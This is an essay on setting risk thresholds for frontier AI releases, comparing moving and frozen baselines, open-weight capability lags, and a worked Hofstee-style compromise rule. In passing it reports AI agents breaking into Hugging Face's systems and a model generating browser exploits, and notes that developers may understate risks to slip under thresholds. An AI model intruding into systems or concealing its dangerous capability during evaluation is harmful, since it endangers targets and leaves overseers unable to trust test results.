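Safeguards take staff time, delay releases and block legitimate requests. Blocking such requests is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same help as attackers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware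 gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both views appear in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

These drawbacks are a reason to drop a safeguard that stops almost nobody. But that decision, like Georgia's lower pass mark for teachers, would be based on consequences, and the model would be just as dangerous as before. The same reasoning would justify dropping only the safeguards against people who can switch to another model, so the chatbot would still need protections against giving bad medical advice.

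### How small increases accumulate

Williams and colleagues argue that standards could erode even if every company assessed its competitors perfectly. One developer might drop its safeguards and others quickly follow, in a "race to the bottom". Small increases in risk might also add up without anyone noticing, which they call a "boiling frog" effect.

In the next table, the initial risk is 100. One rule lets each release add 5% to the current risk, and the other lets no release raise the risk more than 5% above its initial level.

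| Releases | Total risk, moving baseline | Total risk, frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 |
| 5 | 128 | 105 |
| 10 | 163 | 105 |
| 15 | 208 | 105 |
| 20 | 265 | 105 |

If each release adds 5% under the moving baseline, ten releases raise total risk by 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. Each developer can still truthfully report that it added only 5%. A developer whose next model would add 10% can also comply by releasing two models, one after the other, that add 4.9% each.

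If about 15 models near the frontier appeared each year, as in the forecast mentioned earlier, total risk could double within a year. That is the most the rule permits. The actual increase could be smaller, because many releases are less dangerous than models already available and may add almost no risk.

The frozen baseline keeps the total at 105 only if misusers always choose the most dangerous model, so that the others add nothing. If ten models each add 5 through their own accidents, the total is 150. A frozen baseline stops the permitted level from rising with each release, but it doesn't limit the number of models.

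Other industries also set limits for each installation. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits don't change when a competitor builds a worse plant, but the total risk still depends on the number of plants. The paper warns that shifting baselines can create a false sense of safety in AI. Its list of unsolved problems includes how to measure risk in a way that shows how it accumulates across the industry.

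Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They argue that comparing new models with earlier AI systems, rather than with people or tools without AI, can make growing danger look like acceptable progress. In their view, this gradually normalises intolerable risks.

Neither paper measures whether total risk has risen in this way. Jackson and colleagues also go too far when they say most companies' frameworks compare new models with the current state of the art, since OpenAI and Anthropic tie several thresholds to fixed years. Their criticism is fairer for cybersecurity, where OpenAI's threshold gives no year and Microsoft's assessment includes current open-weight models.

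### What the replies fix

OpenAI replies by promising to stay more protective than the competitor whose conduct it cites. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 40%, OpenAI could lower its own to 41%. If the competitor had made the same promise, it couldn't then cite OpenAI to justify going below 40%, because OpenAI would still be more protective. The promise therefore stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other.

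The promise doesn't stop the initial fall from 95% to 41%, and a third developer that blocks only 10% could allow another fall. It also applies only to safeguards, so a new model that is much more capable than the competitor's and slightly better protected could satisfy the promise and still increase the total risk.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk addresses accumulated risk only if the company counts earlier increases as well as the latest one. Otherwise, a company that considers a 5% increase too small to matter could accept ten such increases.

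If developers admitted the total risk, as Anthropic's earlier clause required, others could at least see it accumulate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also recommends that developers disclose more about what drives risk and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A single company can't reduce the combined risk if most of it comes from others, which is why Williams and colleagues think gradual erosion is especially plausible without a regulator or other body to monitor the total.

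Companies also have reasons not to use these clauses. If a company recognises a danger, introduces a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor, it will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues mention the loss of public trust as another reason.

### How far open-weight models trail

The first premise is about timing as well as safeguards, because a closed model may be months ahead of any open-weight one. Researchers estimate this lag by finding when the best closed models reached the scores that the best open-weight models have now. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch's cyber index does the same for cybersecurity. AISI uses its own cyber tests.

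| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The gaps show no clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed. Epoch AI's newest cyber figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

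The lag for a single model is a rough estimate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has a general score of 151.6 in Epoch AI's table, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). This suggests a lag of five to eight months. But the uncertainty interval for K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central estimate for GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days later.

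The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting can lower the scores. Interconnects objects that Epoch AI and CAISI both test models in simple standard setups, without the coding tools that the models learned to use in training.

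### What a lag of several months protects

If a closed model first acquires a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an open-weight model will have it between May and August. Until then, the closed developer's restrictions can keep the ability from almost everyone who would misuse it. AISI describes this period as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed systems to find and repair weaknesses. That may be enough time for a company that can patch its software in three months, but not for a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment.

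After the summer, the restrictions on that ability still stop people who can't or don't switch. Each more capable closed model also starts a new period of protection, so restrictions on the newest abilities continue to matter even if each period is temporary. A company gives up this benefit if it relaxes its safeguards because a competitor is about to catch up, as Anthropic's earlier clause allowed.

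Future lags may be longer or shorter. AISI found some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its July figures don't show whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

An open-weight model's lag on benchmarks can also differ from its lag in the harm it enables. AISI's longer test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The test gives points for early steps, but an attacker who needs to complete the last step gains little from a model that stops a third of the way through. The simulated networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results cover only cybersecurity, so they can't show how soon an open-weight model will match a closed one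 in biology.

Other differences make open-weight models more dangerous than their scores suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them, whereas an attacker might. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. One long attempt with Claude Opus costs $85, which would pay for 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If each of those had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 97%.

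An attacker also needs only a model good enough to defeat current defences, even if better models exist. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users, and each exploit cost about $1,000. GLM-5.3 did this despite being six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index.

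### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

OpenAI applied both absolute and relative standards in August 2025, when it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. For the absolute test, it asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's High threshold. Its researchers retrained the model themselves and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model still didn't reach High in either area.

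For the relative test, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, because at least one existing open-weight model already scored close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b on most of its biological tests.

Epoch AI's general index is consistent with that comparison. On it, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below DeepSeek-R1 (142.2, May 2025) and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (145.8, July 2025). But the uncertainty intervals overlap, and a general score is only weak evidence of ability in biology.

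Because the model passed both tests, the release didn't show which one OpenAI would follow if the results conflicted. They could conflict for a model that reached High but was no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. The absolute threshold would require safeguards, which users of an open-weight model can remove. By the relative test, withholding the model would achieve little. But if its strengths differed from those of an existing model, attackers could still benefit from combining the two.

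Later releases quickly raised the baseline for such a test. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, though still well behind the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 then outperformed it in the joint British and American tests, according to The Decoder, and by October GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. A company that used the best open-weight model as its baseline could have released a more dangerous model in October than in June without seeming to add more risk.

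AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Defenders can use a test at that stage to learn what to expect, and other developers can use it to see how far the baseline has moved, but it comes too late to prevent the release.

### A threshold that every model has passed

An absolute threshold can fail in the opposite way. In the invented trial, the threshold was 20 more successes than with the tools of 2021. The best open-weight model adds 25, the developer's previous model 27, the best competing model 33 and the new model 35, so all four are above the threshold. It still correctly identifies models that can help a novice. But the developer can't use it to decide whether the new model needs more protection than the last one, and a regulator can't use it to choose which of the four to inspect first.

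The European Union's fixed computing threshold has a related problem, because a model above it can now be weaker than one below it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the threshold. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 has a general score of 148, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

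Jackson and colleagues criticise yes-or-no thresholds more generally and would rather estimate the probability of harm. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of factors linked by probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. An estimated probability could keep rising after a yes-or-no result had stopped changing. However, data on attacks that use AI are scarce, so many of the probabilities would have to come from expert judgment, as Angoff's estimates do.

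A developer could instead add a second, higher threshold, as OpenAI does with its Critical level. In the invented trial, a second threshold at 30 extra successes would separate the competing model and the new model from the other two. The developer would also need to keep the threshold at 20. Without it, the developer's previous model would no longer need extra safeguards, although 27 more volunteers in every 100 would still succeed with that model than with the tools of 2021.

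## A compromise rule for AI thresholds, worked through

A fixed threshold may eventually cover nearly every new model, while one tied to competing models can rise for as long as they improve. Hofstee's method, in which a panel limits both the pass mark and the failure rate, could be a compromise. Nobody seems to have published an application of Hofstee's or Beuk's method to AI capability thresholds, so the illustration below uses an invented panel and invented models.

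The panel needs a scale on which to set the threshold. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests testing a model on tasks of increasing difficulty and choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate crosses that figure. Irregular concedes that this loses some information, but many decisions need a single number. Suppose a hazard index measures dangerous abilities this way. It has no upper limit, because testers can always add harder tasks.

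### Turning Hofstee's line round

Because a lower AI threshold is stricter and captures more models, the panel's four questions become:

1. What is the lowest threshold you would find satisfactory, even if no model reached it?
2. What is the highest threshold you would accept, even if every model reached it?
3. What is the smallest share of models that the threshold should capture?
4. What is the largest share you would tolerate?

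Suppose the average answers are 55, 75, 10% and 50%. The panel thinks that a model scoring below 55 doesn't need extra safeguards and that one scoring 75 or more does, even if this means that no model needs them or that every model does.

Hofstee's line pairs the strictest acceptable cut with the lowest failure rate, and the most lenient cut with the highest. For an AI threshold the strictest limit is the lowest number, so the line joins 55 and 10% to 75 and 50%. At a threshold of t, the share on the line is

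share = 10 + 2 × (t − 55)

This line slopes upwards, while the curve showing the share that each threshold actually captures slopes downwards. If the panel kept Hofstee's original direction, the line would slope downwards too, and the two could cross several times or not at all.

### Ten models under three rules

Ten models score 30, 38, 44, 50, 55, 60, 64, 70, 76 and 82 on the hazard index. A threshold captures every model that scores at or above it, so the captured share falls in steps of 10 percentage points as the threshold rises.

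| Threshold | Share captured | Share on the panel's line |
|---|---|---|
| Above 55, up to 60 | 50% | 10% to 20% |
| Above 60, up to 64 | 40% | 20% to 28% |
| Above 64, up to 70 | 30% | 28% to 40% |
| Above 70, up to 75 | 20% | 40% to 50% |

The two shares are equal only at a threshold of 65, where both are 30%. The models that score 70, 76 and 82 must have extra safeguards.

Now suppose every developer replaces its model each year with one that scores 8 points higher. The next table compares the compromise with an absolute threshold of 65 and with a relative rule that captures the top 30% of models by setting its threshold at the third-best model's score.

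| Year | Absolute rule | Top-30% rule | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 65, captures 30% | 70, captures 30% | 65, captures 30% |
| 1 | 65, captures 50% | 78, captures 30% | 70, captures 40% |
| 2 | 65, captures 70% | 86, captures 30% | 75, captures 50% |
| 3 | 65, captures 80% | 94, captures 30% | No crossing |

As models improve, the compromise rule captures more of them but also raises the threshold. A model that scores 72 needs extra safeguards at the start and in the first year, but an identical model released in the second year doesn't. The top-30% rule loosens much faster. By the third year it exempts a model that scores 88, although the most dangerous model at the start scored only 82.

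The compromise can raise the threshold only as far as the panel's upper limit of 75. In the third year, six of the ten models score at least 75, which is more than the 50% the panel would tolerate, and a lower threshold would capture at least as many. The line therefore yields no threshold. To get back to 50%, the panel would have to raise the threshold above 79.

The wording of the second question suggests keeping the threshold at 75, because the panel said it would accept 75 even if every model reached it. The rule then becomes absolute, but its threshold is ten points laxer than at the start, even though nobody has learned anything new about what a model scoring 75 can do. A new panel could choose new limits, but if it raised them only because models had improved, the threshold could keep rising indefinitely.

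### Why models make a poor reference group

A relative cut is easiest to defend when the group is large and stable, because lower scores then probably mean a harder paper. The group of AI models is small and keeps changing. The hazard index uses tasks of known difficulty, so if every score rises by 8, the models have become more capable. Hofstee designed his method for boards that couldn't tell a hard paper from a weak class, and that reason for compromise mostly doesn't apply here.

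With only ten models, a single release can move the threshold. If an eleventh model appears at the start and scores 90, the threshold rises from 65 to 68.2. A model that scores 67 then no longer needs extra safeguards, only because someone released a much more dangerous one. In an examination with 1,000 candidates, one more strong candidate would make almost no difference.

Someone also has to decide which models belong to the group. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counts four models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023, 19 with more than 10²⁴ and 54 with more than 10²³. A threshold of 10²⁵ therefore captures 21% of the models if the group starts at 10²⁴, but only 7% if it starts at 10²³. Under the invented panel's limits of 10% and 50%, the first share would be acceptable and the second would be too low. These counts come from a database of notable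 models, which is more likely to miss small models than large ones, so the true shares are probably lower.

Developers can change the group by choosing which models to release. Suppose one developer owns the models that score 70 and 82, and it releases four variants of the stronger model with the same score and safeguards. The group now has 14 models and the threshold rises to 71.4, so the developer can drop the extra safeguards from its weaker model. A regulator could count each family of models once, but would then have to decide how different two models must be to count separately.

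Developers can also influence the scores. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. This would let only the company's own model escape under an absolute rule, but under the compromise it can also cause a competitor's model to be captured. If the model that should score 70 scores 62 in tests, the threshold falls to 64 and captures the model with that score instead. Even without manipulation, irresponsible developers can shift a moving baseline for everyone by releasing risky models, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

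A more basic problem is that the captured share does not measure harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose basing thresholds for cyber and biological misuse on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with and without AI.

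Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, each success does $1 million of damage, and a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%. The model then raises expected annual harm by $20 million, from $10 million to $30 million. Anterola and colleagues also multiply this increase by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. If it is 0.2 for vetted users and 3 for open weights, the model adds $4 million or $60 million respectively, but a captured share counts it as one model in both cases.

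Estimates of expected harm aren't ready to replace capability scores, though. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber figures as illustrative, and they find the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold. Even their starting estimate, that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The share of models a threshold captures is more useful as a guide to how many models a regulator's staff must deal with, which is a limit much like a fixed number of training places.

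### Replacing the share with the cost of safeguards

If the panel's concern is the cost of safeguards, it can set limits on that cost instead of on the share of models. Suppose it accepts a total annual cost between $20 million and $100 million, and the extra safeguards cost $20 million a year for each model. The line now runs from a threshold of 55 at $20 million to a threshold of 75 at $100 million. The resulting threshold is still 65, which captures three models at a total cost of $60 million a year.

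This version is harder to manipulate with near-copies. If each of the four variants can share its parent model's safeguards for an extra $1 million, the total rises to $64 million and the threshold to 66, so the model that scores 70 still needs its safeguards.

The threshold also depends on the cost of safeguards. If the cost falls to $12 million per model by the first year, the threshold stays at 65 and captures five models, again for $60 million. If the cost doesn't fall, the threshold rises to 70, as it did with shares. Cost is at least a relevant reason to move a standard, because money and staff time spent on one safeguard aren't available for another. But the rule still becomes laxer as models become more dangerous, unless safeguards get cheaper quickly enough. Companies would also supply most of the cost figures, and they have an interest in reporting high ones.

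Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. They describe an older principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", which restricts the role of cost. Under this principle, some risks are intolerable, others are low enough to accept, and for those in between an operator must take whatever precautions are reasonably practicable.

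The invented panel's limits fit this principle well. A model scoring 75 or more would need the full safeguards, whatever they cost, and one scoring below 55 would need nothing extra. Between 55 and 75, a developer would have to adopt cheap protections early and expensive ones only as the score approached 75. This takes account of cost without requiring a single threshold that moves with the number of models. The limits must come from evidence about harm, because the principle doesn't determine them.

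### A fixed threshold with a trigger for review

A regulator could also keep the threshold at 65 and let changes in the field trigger only a review. For example, it might have to review the threshold whenever half the models reach it, which happens in the first year of the invented case. The threshold would stay at 65 until the reviewers published a decision.

This treats the captured share as possible evidence of a mistake, much as an examination board might treat a surprisingly high failure rate. The evidence is often weak. Suppose that six open-weight models above the threshold have been public for a year without causing a disaster. Even if each had an independent 5% chance of causing one in that time, there would be a 74% chance of no disaster. This record is therefore a reason to examine the threshold, but it gives little support for raising it.

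The same development can also support changes in opposite directions. The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses both raising and lowering the European Union's computing threshold. Raising it would reduce the large number of models presumed to pose systemic risk, which would suit the EU's efforts to cut regulation. Lowering it would take into account that DeepSeek and developers who follow its example can build capable models with less computing power. An automatic rule based on how many models exceed the threshold could only raise it, even if models below it had become more dangerous.

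Reviewers should look mainly for changes in the harm that a given score represents. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives the example of a threshold that a model reaches if, when running inside a network, it can write malicious code and move between machines with a high probability that standard security products won't notice. As those products improve, a model needs more skill to do this. If 65 on the index once represented that ability and now represents much less, the reviewers have a good reason to raise the number. A competitor's release is not a good reason, and the argument that raising the number after one leaves total risk unchanged applies only to some kinds of misuse.

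The threshold should also leave room for error. The EU's Code of Practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, requires a safety margin to allow for improvements after testing, tests that understate a model's ability, and safeguards that people get around. If reviewers think serious harm becomes likely at 65 and a model could gain 5 points after testing, the safeguards should start at 60. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out such margins.

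A sudden acceleration could also trigger a review. For the automation of AI research, Anterola and colleagues would measure progress, establish its past trend and check whether a new model breaks it. In the invented case, a jump of 20 points would break the trend, but a steady rise of 8 points a year never would, even when the best model reaches 106. A trend-based test is therefore useful as a warning of unusual progress, but a regulator also needs a fixed threshold to deal with steady progress towards a dangerous level.

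The EU's experience shows why a review needs a deadline, since the power to revise a threshold doesn't oblige anyone to decide whether to use it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a recital in the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory text, under which the computing threshold should change over time and regulators should supplement it with capability tests. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments.

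A review also needs rules for making changes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of artificial general intelligence, gives its highest rating for stability to a threshold that is stated in advance and revised only for future cases, with a record of each version. For the hazard index, if a developer tests a model while the threshold is 65, the reviewers can't judge that result against 70 if they later raise the threshold. The record would also show whether they raised it because defences had improved or because too many companies had complained.

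Companies may still press for a higher threshold at every review, especially if reviews happen only when the threshold captures a large number of models. The regulator can balance this by adding reviews when there may be reason to lower the threshold, such as after a serious incident involving a model below 65 or when a new technique makes weaker models more dangerous. It can also require evidence about harm or defences before any increase.

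A fixed threshold leaves developers worried about competitors with weaker safeguards. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies and a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could still adopt a stricter threshold. If every competitor has to meet the same minimum, a careful developer has less reason to ask for an exception. This depends on an oversight body that can check the measurements and penalise companies that ignore them.

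The regulator's limited staff can be dealt with separately. To handle the growing number of models above a fixed computing threshold, Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models and a larger regulator, or a narrower scope. A regulator that can inspect only 15 models a year could also choose the 15 that seem most dangerous and leave the threshold unchanged. The other models above the threshold would still need their safeguards while they waited for inspection.
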